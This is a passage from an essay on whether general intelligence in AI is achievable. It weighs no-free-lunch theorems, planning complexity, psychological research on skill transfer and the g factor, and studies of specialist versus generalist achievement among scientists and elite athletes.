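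However, nobody could describe or use most of these detectors. They follow no rule, so a description would have to list the answer to every pattern. With just 270 fibers, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for any computer to store. By this count every physical system is ridiculously specialised, so we can't use it to judge whether people are more general than pocket calculators.

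Poggio Lab makes the related point that every function a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into layers of small steps, each of which depends on only a few inputs. A learner that is good at finding this kind of structure could miss nearly all of LeCun's detectors and still find many of the useful ones.

LeCun answers that people may not know what they are missing. We can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, but we lump together the movements of its individual molecules and call them heat. Those movements might have strong structure that we aren't built to perceive. This is a fair reason not to assume that the problems we think of are the only ones.

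LeCun's best example is a thought experiment in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibers into a fixed random order. He is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbors, and signals from neighboring points in the scene would arrive far apart. A learner that started with connections between all its inputs would do equally well with or without the shuffling, so the brain's wiring is specialized for the world as it normally looks.

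People could get around the problem with tools, though. Neighboring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an engineer who recorded the signals could work out their original order and build a second device to restore it. Likewise, people wrote the chess programs that beat Carlsen. Human intelligence looks much broader if we count what people can do with their inventions, as Hassabis did.

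### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that AGI isn't feasible if it has to cover everything computable, because no single learning method works best for every problem. David Wolpert proved the best-known result of this kind in 1996, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues restate it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). According to this result, if every possible problem with yes-or-no answers counts equally, every learner averages exactly 50% on the cases it hasn't seen, the same as tossing a coin.

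An example with three patients shows why. Suppose that A, B and C take the same drug, which either helps (1) or doesn't (0), so there are eight possible combinations of results. A learner sees the results for A and B and has to predict the result for C. One learner, the Copier, always predicts that C will have the same result as B, while another, the Contrarian, always predicts the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copier's prediction for C | Contrarian's prediction for C |
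|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever the results for A and B, two of the eight outcomes match them, one with a 0 for C and one with a 1, so any prediction for C is right in one and wrong in the other. More data doesn't help. If there are 20 patients and we know the results for 15, 32 outcomes remain possible, and the drug helps the next patient in 16 of them.

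The Copier still seems more sensible, because we don't really believe that all eight outcomes are equally likely. Patients with the same disease often respond alike. Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that the drug helps all three patients and 0.3 that it helps none of them, and the other six outcomes share the remaining 0.4 equally, at 1/15 each. If the drug fails for A and B, the probability that it also fails for C is:

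(3/10) / (3/10 + 1/15) = 9/11, or about 82%

Across all eight outcomes, the Copier is now right with probability 11/15 (73%) and the Contrarian with probability 4/15 (27%). The learners are the same as before, and the only change is that some outcomes are now more likely than others.

This undermines the way Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem. With equal weights, a specialised system has no advantage either. A program that has studied only this drug still averages 50% on the next patient. If the theorem were a reason to give up on general systems, it would be an equally good reason to give up on specialised ones.

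Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a learner can do well only if its assumptions fit its problems, but some assumptions fit a much wider range of problems than others. "This molecule rarely helps people over sixty" applies to one drug, whereas "similar cases usually turn out similarly" is useful for drugs, loans, crops and much else.

Another version of the theorem gives them more support. For every learner, there is some problem that it does badly on and another learner solves perfectly. That other learner may simply be a program that ignores the data and always gives the answers that happen to be right for that problem. So no learner can be the best at everything. But universal intelligence doesn't require an agent to be, since it could have the highest weighted total while losing to specialists in many environments.

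The theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, which Wolpert published with William Macready in 1997, is about searching for the best option. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains informally that if a method beats blind random search on one set of problems, it must do worse, on average, on all the others. For example, always walking uphill works well for finding the top of a smooth hill, but badly in a landscape full of small, misleading peaks.

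In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. The set must include every landscape that can be made by shuffling the heights of a landscape already in it. A set of smooth hills doesn't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights of a hill usually produces a jagged landscape.

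Few sets meet this condition. Of the 255 possible sets of functions that give a yes or no for each of three inputs, 15 meet it. With four inputs, 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

### Why one method can learn many things

Goldblum and colleagues argue that short programs can describe much of the structure of real problems, even in very different fields. One line of code can produce a million zeros, but recording a million coin tosses takes about a million bits. Almost all possible sequences are like the coin tosses, and at most 1 in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The no-free-lunch theorem counts every possible problem equally, so it averages almost entirely over noise, which nobody can learn to predict.

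Simplicity helps in any field, as a standard formula makes clear. Suppose a learner finds a rule from n examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that rule. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 examples, there is at least a 99% probability that the error on new cases is at most 19 percentage points higher than on the examples. For a 100-bit rule, the limit is 6 points. The new cases have to come from the same source as the examples, but the formula is the same for medicine and astronomy. The formula doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because if the answers are random, no short rule will fit the examples.

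Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training convolutional neural networks on data they weren't designed for. These networks are meant for images and built on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each column into a pixel and trained the networks on the resulting pictures. The position of a pixel meant nothing, but the networks still learned to predict the answers well. A preference for simple rules was enough to explain almost all of their success.

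Language models are also biased toward simplicity. Goldblum's team generated number sequences from short formulas (for example, n(n + 2) gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when n starts at zero) and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer. Even before training, GPT-2 models with random settings produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

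A program can choose the right method for each problem by trying every method on some spare examples, which answers the common objection that people still have to make that choice. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if a program used 20,000 spare examples to pick the best of 100 million models, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's accuracy on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured accuracy. They also combined a small image network that does well with little data and a large one that needs a lot, adding a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large collections of images.

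These results are about methods and don't show how much a single trained system can do. A network that has learned to predict airline delays can't also predict clicks just because another network of the same design can. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the design behind most large language models, can't carry out many simple procedures, because they do a limited amount of computation for each input. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but transformers can only take a limited amount of text into account. This is one reason Hassabis could only call them approximate Turing machines.

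Wolpert anticipated the argument from simple structure. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he points out that real problems may well not be equally likely, but that we can't choose a method on that basis alone. In the drug example, we could give a probability of 0.3 to each of the two outcomes in which A and B respond alike and C responds differently. The Contrarian would then be right 73% of the time. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) agrees that anyone who replaces the equal weights has to justify the new ones.

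Simplicity isn't a completely neutral standard either, because a program's length depends on the programming language. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. That amount matters little with data from a million patients, but with data from only three it could determine which learner looks better.

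The obvious justification for preferring simple rules is that they have worked well so far. This assumes that the future will resemble the past, which philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have found hard to defend without arguing in a circle. But anyone who expects a specialised system to work on new proteins makes the same assumption. The doubt applies to all learning, so it is no reason to prefer narrow systems to broad ones.

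*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) more bluntly calls the equal weighting absurd for any real situation. Its example of a general learner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones and predicts accordingly. This method works only if the world has some structure, but that structure doesn't have to be specified in advance. No computer can carry it out exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. Real learners have limited time and memory, and Goldfeder and colleagues' arguments about these limits are better than their argument from the theorem.

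### Limited capacity

Goldfeder and colleagues imagine a system with a finite supply of energy. If it divides that energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite number of tasks will do better. This is a sound objection to requiring high performance on every task. But human breadth covers only finitely many tasks, and whether a more specialized system does better on those depends on how much the tasks have in common.

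Suppose a system can store 1,000 rules, and a task takes 100 rules to do competently. If no two tasks share rules, the system can manage ten tasks. If 60 of the 100 rules are the same for every task, each additional task needs only 40 new ones. Twenty tasks then take 60 + 20 × 40 = 860 rules, which the system can store.

A specialist could still use all 1,000 rules for a single task and would probably do it better. How much better depends on how much the extra rules help. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that once a system was competent, extra rules would deal mostly with rare cases. If the rare cases matter most, as they might in a hospital, the specialist has a real advantage.

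Training a system on one task can also make it worse at another, a problem called negative transfer. Because of this, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that also folds laundry could predict protein structures as well as a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization". By this they mean models that send each input to a few of their many internal parts.

This exception considerably weakens their conclusion. If specialised parts inside one system can avoid the interference, a broad system can benefit from specialisation too. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that its best performance still comes from the specialised parts. That may be true, but people could use the whole system for both proteins and laundry.

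### The difficulty of planning

Much of what people mean by being able to "do anything" is planning, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite proofs that planning is extremely hard in the worst case. One of these proofs, by Tom Bylander in 1994, is about problems written in a format called STRIPS. A STRIPS problem has a list of facts that are either true or false, a goal, and a set of actions. Each action requires certain facts to be true and changes others. For example, opening a door might require "I have the key" to be true and make "the door is open" true.

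With 30 facts there are about a billion possible situations, and with 300 there are more situations than atoms in the observable universe. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Almost certainly, then, no method can solve every such problem quickly. In 1998, Michael Littman and others found similar limits for planning when the effects of actions are uncertain.

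Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is possible in practice, and conclude only that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take few resources. A specialised planner can ignore most situations and use the structure of its own field.

But a narrow field can still be hard. In the computer game Sokoban, the player does nothing but push boxes around a warehouse. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban puzzles are, in the worst case, as hard as general STRIPS planning. A program that specialises in Sokoban will get stuck on some large puzzles, just as a general planner will.

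Worst-case proofs also show little about ordinary cases. They rule out a planner that quickly solves every problem, but a general planner could still be useful by solving the easy problems in many fields, even if it failed at the hard ones, as people do.

### The comparison with evolution

Goldfeder and colleagues' last argument comes from biology. An animal that does well in one environment often does worse in another. They cite research by Matthew Forister and others on plant-eating insects, in which a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. Natural selection therefore tends to favor organisms that closely fit their local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues think markets work the same way, and expect customers to abandon AI systems that are too expensive or inaccurate for the work that matters.

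Many of the trade-offs come from having only one body. A bird with a beak strong enough to crack hard seeds can't swap it for a fine one to catch insects, but a computer can store two programs and run whichever it needs. Memory and electricity cost money, so the computer still faces a trade-off, but it may be much smaller than the bird's.

Evolution has also produced successful generalists. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, whereas rats eat nearly anything and live on every continent except Antarctica. Specialists tend to do well in stable conditions, but generalists have an advantage when conditions change. Whether an AI developer should build a specialist or a generalist therefore depends on how predictable the work is, which we can't learn from biology. The comparison with markets doesn't settle the question either, since some customers will pay for the best performance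 on one task and others for a system that can handle whatever comes up.

### How broad can a finite system be?

Any finite system will do worse than some specialist at some task, and will lack the time or memory to solve some computable problems. Hassabis had already conceded most of this in his reply to LeCun, so these limits don't refute his view that people are extremely general.

Goldfeder and colleagues also consider it inconsistent to call AGI general if its definition covers only what people can do, or only important work. But we don't normally use the word so strictly. A general hospital doesn't treat animals, and it may send patients elsewhere for a rare operation. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that humans are paradigm cases of general intelligence and pocket calculators are not, and that we can recognise this without an exact boundary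 between them. In this ordinary sense, general intelligence is clearly possible, because people have it.

None of the limits specifies how many tasks one system can do well enough to be useful. The number can be large, since a human brain running on about 20 watts can learn to speak, drive, cook and do a skilled job. A system also doesn't have to be the best in the world to solve a problem, just as a surgeon doesn't have to be the best in the world to treat a broken arm. How many tasks a system can take on before its performance suffers depends largely on how much of what it learns for one task is useful for the next.

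## Do human skills carry over from one field to another?

Psychologists use the word transfer for the effect that learning one task has on performance at another. Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as algebra and geometry, and far transfer is between dissimilar ones, such as algebra and Chinese. Feigenbaum and his colleagues relied on the claim that little expertise carries over between fields. Psychologists had been testing that claim since the beginning of the twentieth century.

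Around 1900, many teachers defended Latin and geometry by saying that they trained the mind in general. Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested six people on one task, trained them on another until they improved, and then repeated the first test. In a later part of the work, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an "e" and an "s", and tested them on other words before and after. Practice at one task helped with another only where the two had identical elements, and it sometimes made people worse.

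### Chess masters and random boards

The best-known evidence that expertise is narrow comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) compared a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

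The players put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses, and Chase and Simon treated each burst as one remembered unit, or chunk. They suggested that people can hold only about five chunks in mind at once. A master who remembers 20 pieces must therefore remember them in groups of four or five that he knows from earlier games, and a random board contains few of these groups.

The sample was only three players, and each saw just two random middle-game positions in the memory test. Gobet and Waters later tested 36 players and found that stronger players remembered slightly more, even when the pieces and their squares were both chosen at random. This is probably because chance produces a few familiar groups of pieces, and stronger players recognise more of them.

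This is good evidence that chess masters don't have better memories in general. But the experiment didn't test whether someone who knows chess would learn another game faster.

### The fortress and the tumor

Suppose a patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that their combined strength is high only where they meet.

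Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story before giving them this problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time.

| What students read first | Told that a story might help? | Students | Found the solution |
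|---|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story, which they could reread | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory | No | 15 | 20% |
| The fortress story alone, from memory | No | 17 | 41% |

These figures include partial solutions. The 20% is three of fifteen students, and two of those three gave partial answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Probably only one student noticed the connection and used it.

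Students who didn't get the hint remembered about as much of the story as those who did, but most of them didn't notice that a story about an army was relevant to a tumor. Another group started on the tumor problem before reading the story, and they were no more likely to make the connection.

Most people could apply an idea from a distant field, but only after someone gave them a hint. Outside a laboratory there is usually nobody to give one, and people remember far more than three stories. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising too far from a single problem and a few stories. They also suggested that someone who met several similar problems might form a general rule for solving them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) investigated the limits of this effect, reasoning that people may apply such a rule to a new problem more successfully than they apply the examples it came from.

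### Experts after a small change

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, collects many cases in which experts lost their advantage when the task changed:

- Surgeons' years of practice and number of keyhole operations didn't predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. Only earlier practice on that simulator did.
- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowded picture.
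- Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients.
- When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the more expert players found it harder to adapt.
- Expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

In *Visual expertise modulates resting-state brain network dynamics in radiologists*, radiology interns were faster and more accurate than other people at spotting lung nodules, but about the same at recognising faces.

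The bridge and accounting results are harder to interpret. Experts have more habits to unlearn, so a change in the rules can worsen their performance more than a novice's. But an expert bridge player may still beat a novice even after a much larger drop in performance. The larger drop shows that some of the expert's skill depended on the old rules, but the rest may have carried over.

Some of the original experiments also give Kilov less support than his summary suggests. He cites a 2007 trial by Jason Park and others because simulator scores predicted performance with patients poorly. But doctors in that trial who had practised on the simulator did better with their first real patients than those who hadn't, which is a clear case of near transfer.

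Kilov also cites experiments by Merim Bilalić and others, in which chess experts used a familiar solution and missed a better one. The familiar solution reduced experts to the level of much weaker players. But stronger experts missed the better solution less often, so great expertise seems to make people more flexible within their own field.

### Can training improve the mind in general?

If practice could strengthen memory or reasoning as a whole, far transfer should be common. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments) covering 21,968 participants. The table shows how much more the trained groups improved than the comparison groups, in standard deviations. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points.

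| Training | Tested on | All studies, uncorrected | Stricter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory exercises | Other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Memory exercises | Reasoning, language and other abilities | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Music | Other abilities and school subjects | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Other abilities and school subjects | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The stricter estimate includes only experiments in which the comparison group also did something demanding, because people may improve just from expecting to. It also corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With both changes, the estimated far transfer from memory exercises falls from the equivalent of about 2 IQ points to less than a fifth of a point.

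The near transfer is real, though modest. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet's separate analysis of 2,375 children, found larger gains on tests that more closely resembled the training. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements predicts this pattern.

The figures for chess and music are less certain than those for memory exercises. Only three chess experiments had a suitable comparison group. For music, *Near and far transfer* reanalyses a later dataset from Sala and Gobet and finds a significant benefit. According to the paper, Sala and Gobet had excluded near-transfer results for the children who learned music but not for those in the comparison groups.

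Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist." This is a reasonable summary of research on brain training, but too strong as a claim about all learning. Most of the programs studied were fairly short and consisted of games, exercises or lessons in one activity. Years of school seem to do more. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. School teaches reading, arithmetic and ways of reasoning that many other tasks use, so this result is consistent with the idea that transfer depends on shared elements.

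### The evidence for a general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even on tasks as different as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. In a varied set of tests, *g* typically accounts for somewhat less than half of the differences between people's scores.

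Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that people's scores on different tests could be positively correlated even if the brain had no single general mechanism. This would happen if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test used a lot of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important abilities and each test uses 60 at random. Two tests will share about 36 of them, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6.

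General ability predicts how well people learn, whatever its cause. Ian Deary and others followed more than 70,000 English children and reported in 2007 that general ability at age 11 correlated 0.81 with overall exam performance at 16.

The link with job performance is weaker, and researchers disagree about its size. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. Paul Sackett and others lowered this to 0.31 in 2022, and a later analysis by Sackett's group, using only studies from this century, gave 0.22. Someone whose test score is one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people. We would expect that person to perform better than about 70% of workers if the correlation is 0.51, 62% if it is 0.31, and 59% if it is 0.22.

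Much of the dispute is about a statistical correction. Employers can measure performance only for people they have hired, and if they hired those people for their high scores, the scores will vary less than among all applicants. This makes the correlation between scores and performance look smaller than it is, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett's group argued that earlier adjustments were far too large, because many studies had tested existing staff whose employers hadn't used such a test to hire them. Critics, including In-Sue Oh, replied that Sackett's method adjusts too little. On any of these estimates, general ability helps in a wide range of jobs but doesn't explain most of the differences in performance.

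### Why both findings can be true

People who score well in one subject tend to score well in others, even though training in one does little for another. We would expect this if general ability affects how fast people learn each skill.

Suppose Anna gains two points of skill for every hour she practises anything, and Ben gains one. Each spends 100 hours on chess and 100 on French. Anna finishes with 200 points in each and Ben with 100, so the better chess player is also the better French speaker. If Ben then practises chess for another 100 hours, he will catch up with Anna at chess, but his French will stay at 100 points.

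Sala and colleagues give much the same explanation for why some people excel in several fields. They think that people with greater general ability learn faster in any field they take up, so transfer between fields is not needed to explain their success.

Medical studies provide some direct evidence of this. Kyle Wanzel and others (2002), whom Kilov cites to show that surgical skill is narrow, also found that trainees with better spatial ability did better at a complicated operation. *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* (Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier, 2017) found a small overlap between novices' scores on a chest X-ray test and their ability to recognise other objects. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, it is still unknown whether such abilities decide who becomes an excellent radiologist.

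This weakens the argument from human specialists that Feigenbaum and his colleagues made. A chess master who knows little algebra may well have learned chess with abilities that would also have helped with algebra. Correlations also reflect only differences between people. Almost everyone can learn a language, follow instructions and plan a journey, and an ability everyone has to the same degree wouldn't appear in the correlations.

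### A few ideas or many islands?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that intelligence is different from having many capabilities. A calculator has excellent methods for arithmetic, but it can't identify what two of those methods have in common or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may be poor at arithmetic but able to solve a wide range of problems with a few basic ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and they think a vast collection of calculators would only be doing "more with more".

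The main example is the inverse square law. If you double your distance from a source, its effect falls to a quarter. The same rule applies to gravity, electric charge and sound spreading through open space, so someone who understands it in one case can use it in the others.

They also point to how quickly people learn from words. Monkeys and people can both learn by trial and error which symbols go together in each of two contexts, and their brains develop similar patterns of activity. But a person can reach the same result in minutes if somebody explains the task. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an equivalent in a large language model, and considered the intelligence of such models unproven.

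Kilov replies that most human thinking would fail this test too. Students rarely notice that the fortress story is relevant, and experts struggle with small changes. In his view, experts usually look flexible because they have met so many variations that little is new to them. He argues that if we call this intelligence in people, we should also call an AI system made of millions of specialised modules generally intelligent, even if this "archipelago of experts" has no unifying principles.

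Kilov makes a good case against using the inverse square law as a standard for everyday intelligence. He accepts that the law works in many fields, but such ideas are uncommon, and people usually need to know a lot about a field before they can recognise where an idea applies. In an experiment by Laura Novick and Keith Holyoak, only 50% to 68% of students transferred a mathematical method to a new problem, even after the researchers told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

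The same experiments also suggest that people's knowledge of different fields is connected, even though they often fail to find the connection. At least half of those students did transfer the method. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, one sentence of advice was enough for most students to apply a military plan to a medical problem. The hint would have been useless if their knowledge of armies and tumors had been in separate modules with nothing in common.

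Kilov also separates storing patterns from compressing information too sharply. The master in Chase and Simon's study needed a large store of chess patterns to compress a board of 25 pieces into a handful of chunks.

The larger difficulty is that studies of experts measure what people can do after years of specialising, and provide little evidence about how they learned to do it. A neurologist may be poor at diagnosing heart disease but could retrain as a cardiologist, using the same language, reading and reasoning skills. Kilov's archipelago might match people across a huge range of existing tasks, and it would then count as generally intelligent under a definition based on performance. Under a definition that requires the ability to learn new tasks, such as Chollet's, it would also need to be able to create new islands of expertise for itself.

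## Do great achievements come from specialists?

Nobel laureates and Olympic champions have usually spent many years on one activity. This is the basis of a common argument for specialised AI:

1. People who have spent years on one field solve most of the important problems.
2. These people aren't notably able in other fields.
3. So it is depth in one field that solves problems.
4. So AI should be deep in particular fields before it is broad.

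Research on transfer only partly supports the claim that top performers aren't unusually able in other fields, because people who excel in one field often have abilities that would have helped them in another. Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver and test chess players' memories, also won the Nobel Prize in economics. The conclusion about AI holds only if machines have the same reasons to specialise as people do.

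### The burden of knowledge

In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones explained why discoverers might have to specialize more over time. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower area and working with others who know the rest.

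Jones tested this idea on the records of American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and their teams grew by about 17% per decade, enough to turn a team of two into a team of three in thirty years. Inventors also became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. In fields with more to learn, inventors specialised more and worked in larger teams, but they didn't start any later.

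Great achievements are also coming later in life. Jones found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work rose by six years over the twentieth century, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011).

One objection, from a discussion of *Against the burden of knowledge* on the website LessWrong, is that the whole population has aged, which alone would raise the average age. This can't be the full explanation, because Jones also estimated how productive innovators were at each age and found that they had become especially unproductive when young and didn't make up for it later.

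The same discussion points out that new ideas can replace old ones. Chemists don't have to learn alchemy, and symbolic equations spared mathematicians a lot of difficult geometry. If Jones is right, though, such shortcuts haven't kept up with the growth of knowledge. A better objection is that the trends could have other causes. For example, students may take longer over their doctorates because jobs are scarce, and teams may grow because equipment is expensive.

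Even if Jones is right about the cause, larger teams are evidence that many inventions need more knowledge than one person has time to learn. The team as a whole may stay broad even as its inventors become narrower. WCAI's *Burden of knowledge demands new kind of innovator* (2015), about Jones's work, reports that a team also needs somebody who can talk to all the specialists and see how their work fits together.

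### The pivot penalty

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Ryan Hill, Jones and others analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They called this the pivot penalty. It appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and it has grown over time, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

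To measure the size of a move, Hill's team compared the journals that a new paper cites with those its author had cited before:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and b does the same for the earlier papers. To get a · b, we multiply the matching entries and add up the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows in space. A pivot of 0 means the author cites the same journals as before in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means the author cites none of those journals.

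About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers with the largest pivots.

Researchers may change fields because their work is already going badly, so the move may not be what causes the low impact. Hill's team therefore looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which led scientists from many fields to study the virus. Those whose earlier work was furthest from the topic still had less impact than those whose work was closer. This makes reverse causation less likely, but scientists still chose whether to work on COVID-19. Citations also depend partly on reputation, and newcomers to a field are less well known there.

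The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data but suggested other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish. The reviewer also questioned using journals to represent fields and thought the study neglected the benefits of pivoting.

The penalty is good evidence for depth but little evidence for narrowness. Suppose Maria has only ever cited a physics journal, and Tom has always cited a physics journal and a biology journal equally. If each writes a paper that cites only the biology journal, Maria's pivot is 1 and Tom's is 0.29. By this measure, a researcher who already knows both fields hasn't moved very far. The study measures how much researchers' work suffers when they take on something unfamiliar, and researchers with broad knowledge find fewer things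 unfamiliar.

### Varied practice among top performers

The largest body of evidence for breadth is about how top performers spent their early years. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers in science, classical music, sport and chess. They compared the very best adults with those just below them. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and had practised other sports more. On average, the world-class athletes had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

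World-class athletes had practised other sports more than national-class athletes had, by an average of 0.51 standard deviations. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the average world-class athlete had done more of this practice than about 70% of national-class athletes. The difference in varied practice was 0.58 standard deviations for scientists and 0.39 for composers.

The figure for composers comes from 911 operas by 59 famous composers. An opera tended to be more successful if its composer had written more works across all genres, and less successful if the composer had written more operas of the same kind. Güllich and colleagues also cite a study of more than 26,000 scientists, artists and film directors, in which several years of varied work usually came before a "hot streak" of major successes.

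Early stars and adult stars were mostly different people. Only 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had never competed internationally as juniors. Early success was still a good sign, because the odds of reaching the top were 49 times higher for early stars than for everyone else.

Both results can be true because early stars are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 young athletes and 100 of them are junior internationals. If 18 of the 100 succeed as adults and the odds for the rest are 49 times lower, about 44 of the other 9,900 will also succeed. Most of the 62 successful adults were then not junior internationals, even though each junior international had a far better chance of succeeding.

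### Selection among the elite

Critics think the way people become elite could explain the apparent advantage of a slow start and varied practice. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), argues that in the whole population, people who perform better early also tend to perform better as adults, and that this relationship reverses only because the researchers studied an elite group.

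A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose people's talent and early practice are each rated 1, 2 or 3, with equal numbers of people in each of the nine combinations. Adult performance equals practice plus three times talent, so practice helps everyone. But only people whose talent and practice add up to at least 4 stay in the sport.

| Early practice | Average adult performance of everyone | Average among those who stay |
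|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |

Among those who stay, people who practised less do better because only the most talented could stay with so little practice. People who practised a lot could stay with any level of talent. If those who practised their main sport less spent the time on other sports, those sports would appear to have helped them.

Güllich and colleagues also answer two other statistical objections, that there is little variation among elite performers and that extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones. They reasonably reply that neither would explain why early and peak performance are negatively related among the best adults. However, the kind of selection in the example does produce a negative relationship.

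Selection on adult results is not enough to support the critics' argument, at least in the example. If we pick only people with an adult score of 10 or more, those with more practice still score higher. The reversal comes from an earlier filter that weighs talent and practice differently. Sport has many possible filters, such as youth squads, scholarships and teenagers' decisions to quit. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that uses simulations and records from chess and athletics, finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the effects of early advantages. The size of the distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite.

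The data from elite performers can't show whether a typical young physicist would benefit from also studying philosophy. An experiment could, but it would have to assign children to different kinds of practice and follow them for decades.

These studies also compare different kinds of specialist. An Olympic swimmer who played soccer as a child still specialized in swimming, and Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that many world-class adults had done considerable practice in their own discipline. At most, the results suggest that it helps to start broad and specialize later, which would be the reverse of the order the argument recommends for AI.

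### Nobel laureates' hobbies

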